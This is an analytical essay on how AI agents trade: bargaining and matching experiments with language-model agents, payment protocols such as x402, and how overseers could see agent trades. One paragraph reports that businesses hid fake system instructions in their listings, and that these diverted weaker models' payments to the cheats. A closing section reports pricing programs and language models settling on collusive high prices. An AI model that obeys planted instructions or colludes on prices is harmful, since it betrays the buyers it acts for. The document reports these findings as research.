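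When the agents knew only how buyers ranked by value and how sellers ranked by cost, those using Claude Opus 5.5 realized 94.6% of the possible gains from trade and those using Grok 4.7 realized 97.4%. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, those shares fell to 64.1% and 62.1%, because agents used the extra information to demand more. For example, a seller who knows that a buyer values an hour of computing at $10 may ask for $9, while the buyer, knowing that her cost is zero, may bid $1, so they don't trade.

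In one-to-one bargaining with up to six messages, the effect of exact information about the other side's limits depended on the model. Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation from zero for no deal to one for an even split. Exact information raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Honest disclosure therefore probably won't make direct dealing work well unless the agents also commit in advance to splitting the difference. On a large exchange with a single price, agents would be less tempted to exploit knowledge of each other's limits.

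### When one side has the better agent

Neeman and Vulkan's traders differ in how much they value the good. Agents also differ in skill, which could change who wants to leave. Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate on both sides, then replaced it on one side with a weaker model. Weaker sellers earned 7% to 14% less, while weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. These figures cover only the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pair of models. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so the figures presumably reflect house sales more than phone sales.

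Anthropic found a similar pattern with real belongings in Project Deal. It ran four copies of the market at once for the same 69 employees. In two copies, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus copies, which produced 186.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four copies, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller did, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People's instructions to their agents about negotiating style made no measurable difference.

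Sellers using Opus got an average price of $24.18 from buyers using Haiku, compared with $18.63 from buyers using Opus. On an exchange with a single price, a better agent can't get a better price for the same thing at the same moment. Owners of weak agents would therefore have good reason to move to one, and owners of strong agents would lose their easiest partners. Differences in skill, like differences in eagerness, could in principle cause direct trade to unravel. But a buyer who values the good highly and has an excellent agent might keep haggling as long as weaker agents remain.

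The theorem assumes that traders know roughly what they would gain in each place, but people may not notice when they get a bad price. Participants in Anthropic's experiment rated deals made by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. People who can't tell that they got a bad price won't send their agents elsewhere, though an agent that checked the exchange price before every deal could tell them. The goods in this experiment, such as a broken folding bike, would usually have no exchange price because hardly anyone else sells the same thing.

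### Custom work

For goods that differ, finding the right partner can matter more than the price. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, removed prices. Five agents, such as job seekers, had to pair off with five others, such as companies, and everyone knew everyone's preferences. The agents used GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some markets they negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. In others, each job seeker submitted a ranking, and a central procedure matched the two sides.

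One of these procedures, deferred acceptance, has each job seeker apply to her favorite company. Each company provisionally keeps its best applicant and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices, and this repeats until there are no more rejections. If everyone ranks honestly, the result is stable, meaning that no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to the partners they have. The procedure produced stable matches at least 86% of the time in every setting. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, they reached stable matches at most 60% of the time.

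Free negotiation improved when job seekers could choose whom to approach. Its matches were still usually less stable than those from deferred acceptance, but in three settings they were stable 99% or 100% of the time. This supports the argument that good search makes direct dealing more competitive, although searching among five companies whose preferences are public is close to the easiest kind of search. The central procedure benefited from the agents' honesty. In two of the harder sets of preferences, agents submitted their true rankings 95% of the time on average, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment.

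Search was much harder in *Magentic Marketplace*, where agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or contractors among up to 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and features, and a purchase that lacked any of them was worth nothing. When the platform gave each agent the three businesses that fitted best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. All the models did worse when agents had to write their own search queries.

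Longer lists of results made things worse still. In the restaurant market, going from three results to 100 lowered customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but otherwise an agent that stops at the first acceptable quote loses most of the benefit of easy search.

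The models did better when somebody else had already made a shortlist, even though they could have read every option. This is a problem for Shahidi and colleagues' prediction that an agent will read thousands of freelancers' profiles where a person reads a few. Until that changes, whoever makes the shortlist, usually a platform, will have a good deal of power. Free conversation also let some dishonest businesses hide fake system instructions in their descriptions, which a sealed bid consisting only of a number could not contain. With weaker models, including GPT-4o, these instructions often diverted every payment to the cheat, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune.

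After two agents find each other, they still have to agree on terms. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. The agents had to agree on a price and other terms, such as delivery speed or the length of a lease, and neither side knew how much the other cared about each term. Suppose fast delivery of labeled recordings is worth $900 to the pump maker and costs the contractor an extra $200. They should agree on fast delivery and a higher price. If they settle for slow delivery, they lose $700 of surplus that they can't recover by changing the price.

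The agents usually reached agreement, running out of time in only 0.6% to 8.2% of tasks, depending on the model. But the average deal left between 33% and 43% of the possible surplus unrealized, even though the tasks listed the available options for each term. Adding more buyers or sellers lowered the average score from 36.4 out of 100 to 30.7. This drop may partly reflect poor choices of partner, because the score compares each deal with the best one any pair in the market could have made. The score also rewards speed and an even split.

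An exchange can't solve this problem for custom work, but for now agents that negotiate such contracts on their own miss much of what a careful negotiator could gain. The results weaken Rothschild and colleagues' argument that platforms lose their purpose once agents can explain unusual requests to each other. Liu and colleagues' agents could explain whatever they liked but often failed to work out which terms mattered most to the other side.

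### An experiment in which agents choose

Most of the models in these experiments are older than those in use in December 2026. Newer agents will probably be better at searching and at keeping secrets, but they won't necessarily make markets work better. GPT-5.4 held out longer than its smaller version and realized less surplus, and Claude Opus 5.5 did much worse once it had access to everyone's limits.

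To test unraveling directly, researchers would have to let agents choose where to trade, as Kugler, Neeman and Vulkan did with people. Chupilkin's market is a convenient place to start because the theory makes a precise prediction about it. Suppose the exchange price is 67.50, negotiators meet at random, and every pair that would gain from trading splits the difference.

| Trader | Gain on the exchange | Average gain from haggling, all eight present | Average gain from haggling, after the first four leave |
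| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer, value 100 | 32.50 | 21.88 | has left |
| Buyer, value 90 | 22.50 | 16.88 | has left |
| Buyer, value 70 | 2.50 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| Buyer, value 50 | 0 | 3.13 | 0 |
| Seller, cost 30 | 37.50 | 23.75 | has left |
| Seller, cost 45 | 22.50 | 16.25 | has left |
| Seller, cost 65 | 2.50 | 8.13 | 1.25 |
| Seller, cost 85 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 |

Buyers with values of 100 and 90 and sellers with costs of 30 and 45 should move to the exchange first. The 70 buyer and the 65 seller would rather haggle while those four are around, because they sometimes get a bargain from one of them. After the four have gone, the 70 buyer and the 65 seller can trade profitably only with each other, and half the time they meet someone else, so they do better on the exchange too. The 50 buyer and the 85 seller are left with no worthwhile trade.

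A real test would need more traders, so that one bid couldn't move the price much. Ten copies of each trader would make 40 buyers and 40 sellers. They could spend five rounds haggling and five in a call market to learn what both are like. Then, in each of 25 rounds, every agent would see the latest prices and the number of traders at each venue before choosing one or sitting out. The negotiators should be able to make counteroffers and walk away to another partner, since limiting them to one proposal each would bias the test toward the exchange.

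Such an experiment could produce false positives. Language models are trained on a lot of economics writing and might choose a venue called an exchange because textbooks praise exchanges, so the venues should have neutral names. Each model should be assigned each value and cost equally often, or a difference in skill could be mistaken for a difference in eagerness to trade. Counting the agents at each venue isn't enough, because a buyer who can't trade anywhere may stay at either one. Better measures are which agents leave first and how much surplus those still haggling could create together.

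The agents could also all get stuck in direct negotiation. An experiment could test this by allowing conditional orders in half of the markets. If trade moved to the exchange only in those markets, coordination would be the main obstacle to the move.

Small changes to the design would test the rival positions. Negotiators could be allowed to query all 40 sellers before choosing one. If the 100 buyers then avoided the exchange, that would be good evidence for direct dealing, particularly if a small exchange fee was enough to keep them away. If a second call market opened and both markets kept their customers for 25 rounds, that would support the prediction that trade splits. Giving every seller several units at the same cost would test the case most like computing hours, where sellers have the most to lose from a single competitive price.

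## How agent commerce was organized in late 2026

By late 2026, agents were shopping on people's behalf and buying data and computing power for developers, mostly at prices sellers had set in advance. No published figures indicated that agents were bidding for these things on an exchange. Concentration was clearest in payments. Coinbase relayed nearly two-thirds of the agent payments on Base, the blockchain researchers had studied most closely, although most of those payments only moved money within groups of linked wallets.

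Buying goods for people is a different business from buying services for software to use. When Muse, Meta's personal agent, orders a pair of headphones, a person receives them and a shop gets paid, often by card. Only shops, card companies and agent providers know how much people's agents spend this way. When a developer's agent pays two cents to query a language model, nobody looks at the individual purchase, but the payment may appear on a public blockchain, so researchers can count such purchases fairly precisely.

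### How agents find sellers

*AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that a year ago Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, expected agent shopping to depend on protocols that take some technical skill to use. He now attributes its growth to the sudden popularity of personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure counts accounts rather than purchases, and there seem to be no public figures for either company's share of agent shopping.

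Neither Muse nor Dots belongs to a retailer, so in principle each can compare many shops, if the shops allow it. Amazon sued to keep out one such agent, which is part of the AI search company Perplexity's browser, Comet, and shops on Amazon for the user. In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the agent (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on August 4. It thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*), because the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts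 Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

On September 10 the court left that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so Perplexity's agent can shop on Amazon for now. The lawsuit was still going on when Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) covered the first ruling in August. The reported rulings don't seem to require Amazon to make its pages easy for outside agents to use. Amazon has no general objection to agents that spend money, and its cloud business has sold a payment service for them since August, with limits on budget and time, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026).

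Agents that buy from other software can look for sellers in the Bazaar, a catalog that Coinbase runs. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) found 25,163 services there in June 2026 that accepted payment on Base. These services shared only 811 payment addresses, two of which accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 in total. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had received at least one payment and 249 had earned at least $10. When Ling and colleagues sent a request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 returned a price.

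Coinbase runs the main catalog, but a listing in it doesn't bring much business. The catalog's 20,000 near-identical listings could still do harm, because many of the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* took the first offer they got, and an agent like that might well pick one of them.

On June 30, 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened OKX.AI, a marketplace where agents can hire one another and settle payments. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) describes OKX.AI's intended users as crypto developers and people who run a business alone. OKX.AI looks more like a platform than an exchange. Its agents get digital wallets and lasting identities, and developers build applications that other users can hire. OKX's marketing chief thinks agent commerce could be worth a trillion dollars within five years, but the company has a commercial interest in that forecast,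 which is little evidence of how much trade OKX.AI has attracted.

### Sellers set the price

x402, Coinbase's payment protocol, leaves the price to the seller. Coinbase lists three options. The seller can charge a fixed price, have the buyer authorize a maximum and then charge for what it used, or collect a batch of payments later. None of the three lets a buyer make an offer.

Hardly anyone uses the option with a maximum. Ling and colleagues found 259 services on Base that advertised it, but 185 came from one address that had never settled a payment. All 11 addresses offering it had earned at most $1,041, including income from fixed prices.

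Haggling probably isn't worthwhile at the usual prices. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that more than 87% of the x402 payments that the analytics company Chainalysis counted on Base were for less than 10 cents. The largest category is access to language models, as FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports, with an answer costing perhaps two cents and a piece of code eight. Haggling that cut the price of a two-cent answer by a fifth would save 0.4 cents, but it would take calls to a language model, which could easily cost more. A firm that buys 100,000 answers a month could save $400, so it has good reason to negotiate, though it would probably do so once and then pay the agreed rate. An auction for each answer would have the same problem as haggling over each one.

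Roberts imagines agents haggling over whether a piece of data should cost 50 or 75 cents, but gives no example of agents that already do. The best-documented case of agents bargaining over real goods is probably still Anthropic's Project Deal. PYMNTS's account of OKX.AI covers how agents pay each other, but not how they agree on a price. When people's agents shop on a site like Amazon, they presumably pay the listed price, as their owners would.

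### One payment, step by step

Suppose the pump maker's agent needs today's steel prices, and a data service sells them for five cents through x402. When the agent requests them, the server replies with the fee, the payment address and the currencies it accepts. The agent then repeats its request with a signed payment.

The server passes the signed payment to a facilitator, a company that checks payments and submits them to the blockchain. If the facilitator approves, the server looks up the steel prices and has the facilitator settle the payment. Once the facilitator confirms that the money has moved, the server sends the prices to the agent. Cloudflare's *x402* notes that a server can also check the payment itself, so facilitators are optional. But they pay the blockchain's fee for each transaction, which makes them attractive to both buyers and sellers.

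Developers decide to let an agent spend when they put money in its wallet, and nobody approves the individual purchases. In late 2025, the median time between the first deposit in a wallet and the first purchase from it was 73 days. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 18 minutes, and about 90% of qualifying active wallets received more money within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work rather than experiments. That may be right, but an operator who set up hundreds of wallets to pay himself would produce similar figures.

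### Who relays the payments, and how many are real

Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. Coinbase relayed 63.5% of them, and the next two facilitators, PayAI and Daydreams, relayed 17% and 9%. On Solana, another blockchain, the facilitator Dexter relayed 68%, PayAI 29% and Coinbase less than 2%. The choice of currency was even more concentrated. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) found that 99.6% of the value across Base, Solana and Polygon moved in USDC, a digital dollar issued by Circle.

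Most of these payments don't look like purchases. Ling and colleagues traced where the wallets on Base got their money and where it went next.

| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

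One operator, for example, put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to a single address, almost a quarter of all payments on Base. More than 98% of the money went back to the wallet that had supplied it, so the exercise cost about $6,900. Ling and colleagues don't accuse anyone of fraud, and they allow that a linked group could be a company keeping internal accounts for real customers. Even so, such payments aren't trade between independent parties.

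Operators have a reason to do this, because public rankings sort services by number of payments and the facilitators cover the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled only about $356,000. When Coinbase started charging for each payment on January 1, 2026, daily payments fell by roughly 684,000, although some operators were shutting down their wallets at about the same time.

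Only $187,861, or about $670 a day, demonstrably went to services in Coinbase's catalog from payers with no identified link to the seller. Ling and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on genuine trade, although some of those payers and sellers may be linked in ways that the blockchain doesn't reveal. The upper bound is $20.3 million, which includes every payment they couldn't prove to be fictitious.

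Hodge, who works for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, used different tests and also got small numbers. He started with $52.7 million in payments since May 2025 and removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between $154,000 and $1.9 million (0.6% to 7.5%) seemed to come from agents rather than ordinary scripts. But his tests count a payer as an agent only if its payments vary in amount. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that keeps buying the same five-cent steel prices would look like a script. Because fixed prices are so common, he may be missing many agents.

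Some published figures are much larger. OpenZeppelin (2026) reports 75 million x402 payments worth $24 million in a recent 30-day period. Ling and colleagues counted about 145,500 a day on Base in the first half of 2026, or 4.4 million in 30 days. OpenZeppelin's figure may cover other blockchains and a busier month, but a gap that wide also suggests a looser counting rule. Bitquery counts signed USDC transfers of every kind and reports $2.59 billion for August 2026 alone. About 90% of that money moved on the Arbitrum blockchain, in only 1.9% of the payments. Hodge estimates that agents move between $5,000 and $11,000 a month, less than 1/200,000 of Bitquery's total.

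Coinbase's 63.5% is a share of all x402 payments on Base, including payments that wallets make to themselves, so its share of real purchases could be quite different.

### Cards and competing protocols

Mastercard handles payments for both kinds of agent commerce. Its Agent Pay program, started in 2025, lets personal agents such as Muse pay retailers and settle parking tickets. In June 2026, Mastercard added Agent Pay for Machines, for small, frequent payments between programs. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) gives the example of a merchant's agent that sets up an online shop by buying a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages. Agent Pay for Machines has more than 30 initial partners, including Coinbase, Stripe, Cloudflare and OKX, according to Mastercard (2026).

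In October Mastercard showed a tool that runs advertising campaigns for small businesses. In the demonstration Roberts describes, a woman who makes granola bars gives her agent $400, and the agent buys social media advertising along with the pictures, music and script. Roberts reports that Mastercard built the tool on x402, which can carry card payments as well as digital currencies. If many x402 payments move to cards, counts from public blockchains will not include them.

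Hodge describes four protocols for agent payments, which do different jobs. Google's AP2 checks that a user authorized a purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets a user buy from a shop during a conversation with an AI assistant. Only x402 and MPP compete directly, since both let software pay for services. Stripe wrote MPP with a company called Tempo. Dune explains that an agent using MPP can authorize a spending limit and then make many small payments without recording each one on a blockchain. More than 100 services accepted MPP at launch, including Dune, which charges five cents a credit for data queries. Visa has written a version for cards.

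Many of the same companies are behind these protocols. Coinbase has handed x402 over to a foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, whose 40 members include Google, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and Amazon Web Services (Linux Foundation, 2026). So Stripe helps to govern x402 while promoting x402's main rival. Shared governance should stop Coinbase from changing the protocol to suit itself, but one facilitator could still relay most of the payments.

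### Who bears the loss

In the steel example, the data service looks up the prices before it receives the money. If the settlement fails, it can refuse to send the result, but it has already done the work. The pump maker takes a greater risk because its agent pays before seeing the prices. An x402 payment includes no step to check that the prices are correct or to refund the money if they aren't.

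For a five-cent purchase this hardly matters, since complaining would cost more than five cents, and the agent can buy from someone else tomorrow. Limits on the agent's wallet or session also cap how much it can waste. But they don't protect against the bigger danger, which is that the pump maker relies on a wrong steel price when it bids for a contract and loses $20,000.

Larger jobs, such as translating the pump manual, need more safeguards. OpenZeppelin mentions ERC-8183, an emerging standard for holding an agent's payment in escrow on a blockchain. Escrow would protect the translator from a client who can't pay, and the client from a translator who never delivers. Someone would still have to decide whether a poor translation counts as delivery.

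Mastercard promises "guaranteed settlement" for Agent Pay for Machines, with both cards and digital currencies. This presumably means that the seller gets paid, which is close to half of what a clearing house does. It doesn't mean that the buyer gets what it ordered. People who pay by card can usually dispute a charge, so they probably keep some of that protection when they shop through an agent. But disputes tend to depend on whether the cardholder authorized the purchase, and someone whose agent bought the wrong headphones did, in a sense, authorize it.

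### Where the concentration is

Ling and colleagues measure concentration as the smallest number of parties that together account for more than half of an activity. The table applies the same measure to listings and currency, using their figures for Coinbase's catalog and Hodge's figures for USDC.

| Activity | Fewest parties that account for more than half |
| --- | --- |
| Relaying payments on Base | 1 (Coinbase) |
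| Issuing the currency, on three blockchains | 1 (Circle) |
| Posting listings in Coinbase's catalog | 2 |
| Receiving payments on Base | 3 |
| Making payments on Base | 3 operators, counting linked wallets together |

In purchases by software, payment is concentrated, but each seller sets its own price. A few personal agents may play a similar role in shopping, with shops still setting prices. Muse's 10 million accounts make this plausible, but without figures for what the agents buy, it remains a guess.

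Of the three positions on where trade will go, direct dealing looks closest to current practice, since buyers pay sellers without a central market in between. But the arguments for it assume that agents search widely and bargain well, and there is little sign of either. The 40 addresses that receive the most payments on Base share hardly any payers, and a typical pair shares none. On Solana, 95% of payers send at least 90% of their payments to a single address. Nothing in the data suggests that agents shop around, though this isn't strong evidence against search, because so much of the traffic comes from operators who pay themselves.

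A split among rival venues is more plausible in shopping, where people's agents already deal with many separate retailers. If the Perplexity ruling holds, it will be harder for a large retailer to make customers use the retailer's agent, and trade could stay split without locking anyone in. It is too early to tell whether purchases made by software will also be split among rivals. Coinbase's catalog, OKX.AI and the MPP directory resemble rivals, but it isn't clear that they sell the same things.

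The absence of exchanges is only weak evidence against Neeman and Vulkan's theorem, which requires a large number of traders in the same good. If the floor of $670 a day consisted entirely of five-cent payments, there would be about 13,400 payments a day, spread over hundreds of sellers of different things, which is too few in any one good for an exchange to be much use. The steady use of posted prices also fits the experiment in which sellers whose units all cost the same to produce kept posting prices instead of moving to an auction. Sellers of language model answers are probably in a similar position, since each extra answer probably costs about as much as the last. But x402 gives sellers almost no other way to set prices, so their choice isn't very informative.

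### How a move to exchanges would show up

If trade in computing hours or model calls moved to an exchange, competing sellers of the same thing would charge the same price at any moment, and that price would change during the day with demand. If haggling were widespread, one seller would charge different buyers different amounts for the same service. Blockchain records include the amounts paid, so researchers could look for either pattern after removing the artificial payments and matching each remaining payment to what it bought.

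The shape of the payment network would be less helpful. An exchange that collected buyers' money and then paid the sellers would at first look just like the operators that Ling and colleagues found, with thousands of wallets paying into one address. But an exchange would then pass the money on to many unrelated sellers instead of returning it to whoever funded the wallets.

An earlier sign of centralization would be a protocol change that lets buyers submit bids, which neither x402's current pricing options nor MPP's sessions allow. If the x402 foundation added bidding and several sellers of the same service accepted bids through a shared venue, that would be better evidence than any rise in the number of payments. The evidence would be stronger still if the agents with the most urgent jobs moved there first, as the theorem predicts, but only the venue's operator would have the bids needed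 to check this.

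## What an overseer can see under each structure

An exchange gives overseers a better view of trading than direct negotiation, mainly because its operator receives every offer, including those that nobody accepts. But regulators can see much of the trading without an exchange. US bond dealers have had to report their trades since 2002, and publishing the prices lowered trading costs even though buyers and sellers still negotiated directly. Reporting works less well for quotes that never lead to a trade, and neither an exchange nor a reporting rule reveals why an agent acted as it did.

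### The records a trade leaves

Suppose the pump maker's agent pays $8 on Friday for a computing hour that usually costs $5, and the pump maker suspects the suppliers of fixing the price. An investigator would want to know what price each supplier asked, what other buyers bid, whom each agent was acting for, what the agents told one another and where the money went. The table shows who would normally have that information.

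| Record | Exchange | Platform | Direct negotiation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offers | Operator has all of them | Operator has listings and posted prices | Each agent has only those it sent or received |
| Failed offers | Operator has them, if it keeps its message logs | Operator has them if agents bargain through its system | Many agents each have a few, and can delete them |
| Identities | Operator or broker knows the account holder | Operator knows the account, but the name may be false | Perhaps only a wallet address |
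| Messages | Few or none, since traders only send orders | Operator has them if agents talk through its system | The agents' owners or providers may have logs |
| Price | Operator has it and usually publishes it | Operator has it if the deal closes on the platform | The two parties have it |
| Payment | Clearing house or bank | Platform or payment company | Card company, bank or public blockchain |

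If the hour traded on an exchange, the investigator could learn from the exchange's operator alone that suppliers had offered 300 hours that day instead of the usual 500, and that nobody had asked less than $8. A platform's records would show how posted prices changed, but probably not how much buyers would have paid. If the agents dealt directly, the pump maker could hand over the 50 quotes its own agent collected, but the investigator would have to ask the 50 suppliers for everything else. The payment record would show that $8 went to a supplier, but not what the payment was for or what prices the other 49 had quoted.

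Even the exchange's records would show only that 200 hours were missing, not whether the processors were busy, broken or deliberately idle. To find that out, the investigator would need the suppliers' own usage logs.

To investigate a dangerous mistake in the pump manual, an overseer needs the instructions, the drafts, and the messages between the translation agent and its subcontractor. The price of the job hardly matters. A platform that hosted the work would have these records, but an exchange would not, because it would never have handled the job. A platform therefore probably gives an overseer the best view of custom work.

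### Races in the message log

An exchange's message log records failed attempts to trade, which can matter more than they seem to. Suppose a supplier is offering an hour of computing time at $6 when a large data center breaks down, raising the hour's value to $8. Ten agents try to buy at $6 while the supplier tries to withdraw the offer. Ordinary trading data would show only one sale at $6, but the message log would also show the nine failed purchases and the supplier's attempt to cancel, which came too late.

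Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used logs like this to measure such races on the London Stock Exchange. They obtained every message about the shares of 350 large UK companies over nine weeks in 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, and races made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

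Before this, it was hard to disprove either the critics who said that fast traders had rigged the market or the lobbyists who called the problem a myth. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains that the usual data show only the winners of a race, so nobody could be sure that one had happened.

This is good evidence that a central venue makes better oversight possible. But the researchers, two of whom worked at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, got the messages through a request under financial services law. They knew of no earlier study using such data, although exchanges had presumably kept it for years.

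An exchange's log also covers only that exchange. American shares trade on dozens of venues, and Aquilina and colleagues note that a price change on one can start a race on all the others. To reconstruct such a race, an investigator has to combine records from several companies whose clocks may disagree. In November 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule that would make firms keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). That is at least 5,000 times the typical winning margin in London races, so the firms' own records wouldn't show who had acted first.

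### When bond dealers had to report

The US corporate bond market had no central venue to watch. In July 2002, the body now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) started TRACE, a system to which dealers must report every trade. The reporting deadline was initially 75 minutes after the trade. FINRA published prices and amounts for the largest, safest bonds right away and added the others in stages until 2005.

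*The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2019) used those stages to isolate the effect of publication. FINRA was already collecting trade data on some bonds before it published the data, so the paper could compare bonds whose prices had just become public with bonds whose prices were still secret. Publication cut the cost of a round trip, in which a dealer buys bonds and resells them, by 18.5%, and by 22.9% for the last group, mostly riskier bonds. Customers saved about $605 million a year.

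*Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2005), an earlier study, found a larger effect. It estimates that institutions' trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds covered by TRACE and by 20% for bonds not yet covered. The two studies cover different trades and use different methods, which may explain much of the gap. But if publishing trades in covered bonds also made uncovered bonds cheaper to trade, comparing the two groups will understate the benefit of publication, so 18.5% may be too low.

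The benefits were uneven. The number of trades in the last group of bonds fell by 71.1%. Asquith and colleagues trace the drop to trades of less than $100,000, which supporters of TRACE had expected to increase. The total value traded didn't change significantly. Customers still paid more than dealers trading with one another did.

For computing hours, a system like TRACE would probably help agents even more than it helped bond investors. The pump maker's agent could check the last hour's prices before accepting $8, and unlike a person, it would do so every time. Such a system would help much less with translations. Two trades in the same bond are for the same product, but manuals differ, so knowing that one cost $400 to translate is little help in pricing another.

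### Combining reports from many venues

TRACE covers completed trades in one kind of asset. The US has also tried to collect fuller records from markets where trade is spread out, with mixed results.

Swaps, such as the interest-rate contracts that customers negotiate with dealers, were largely hidden from regulators before the 2008 financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required swap trades to be reported publicly, much as bond trades are. It also created swap data repositories, companies that collect details of the contracts and pass them to regulators. The data were nearly useless at first. In 2013 Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the agency that oversees most US swaps, said that its staff couldn't find the "London Whale", a trading position that had lost JPMorgan about $6 billion the year before. Part of the problem was that firms reported the same information in different formats.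 Regulators who required agents to report trades would have the same problem if each marketplace described an hour of computing in its own way.

The Consolidated Audit Trail is more ambitious. The SEC ordered the exchanges to create it in 2012, and they finished in 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), if a share order goes from one broker to another and then to an exchange, each firm reports its own step with an identifying number, and the system uses those numbers to link the steps into a single history that includes changes and cancellations. Investigators can use this history to look for spoofing, in which a trader posts offers and plans to cancel them before anyone accepts, to give a false impression of demand. An older system that covers only completed trades can't show the canceled offers.

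The same method could trace the pump manual through a chain of agents if each one passed on a job number when it hired the next. If any agent left out the number, the trace would stop at that agent.

Several of the audit trail's gaps would matter for agent commerce. In January 2026 the SEC stopped requiring reports of electronic replies to requests for quotes when the replying firm still has to take another step before a trade can happen. It decided the information wasn't worth the difficulty and cost of collecting it. If the pump maker's agent asked 50 suppliers for non-binding quotes, a system with this exemption would record the resulting purchase but not the other 49 replies. Spoken offers on exchange floors are also exempt until July 2030. Agents' messages are already text, though, so they should be cheaper to collect than speech on a trading floor or by telephone.

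A foreign investor who shows different brokers different documents may appear under several customer numbers. Firms report to the audit trail by the next morning, but regulators may not get corrected, linked data until six days after the trade, which is soon enough to reconstruct a fraud but much too late to interrupt one.

It also costs far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. But the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, and at that volume $248 million is only about $1.60 per million events. This excludes what firms spend on reporting, but it suggests that the cost of storage and processing alone wouldn't rule out a similar system for five-cent purchases.

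Reporting duties can replace an exchange as a source of prices, at least for uniform goods and when a regulated company takes part in every trade, such as a bond dealer or a stockbroker. When two agents deal directly, there may be no such company. The payment company is the obvious candidate to report the trade, but it knows how much the buyer paid and not necessarily what they bought.

### High prices without an agreement

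Collusion between pricing programs would be hard to detect under any of these structures because it may leave no incriminating message. In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, which Hadfield and Koh review, simple programs that set prices by trial and error learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both prices then climbed back. Nobody had told the programs to punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models also reached high prices, and did so quickly. Small changes in the wording of the models' instructions affected the prices.

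Software can also overcharge without punishing anyone. Hadfield and Koh describe research in which programs seem to settle on high prices because they experiment too little to find that lower ones would earn more. In a simulated financial market, trading programs learned from random losses that aggressive trading was costly, so they all traded cautiously. There is also some evidence from real markets, particularly German petrol stations after pricing software arrived in 2017.

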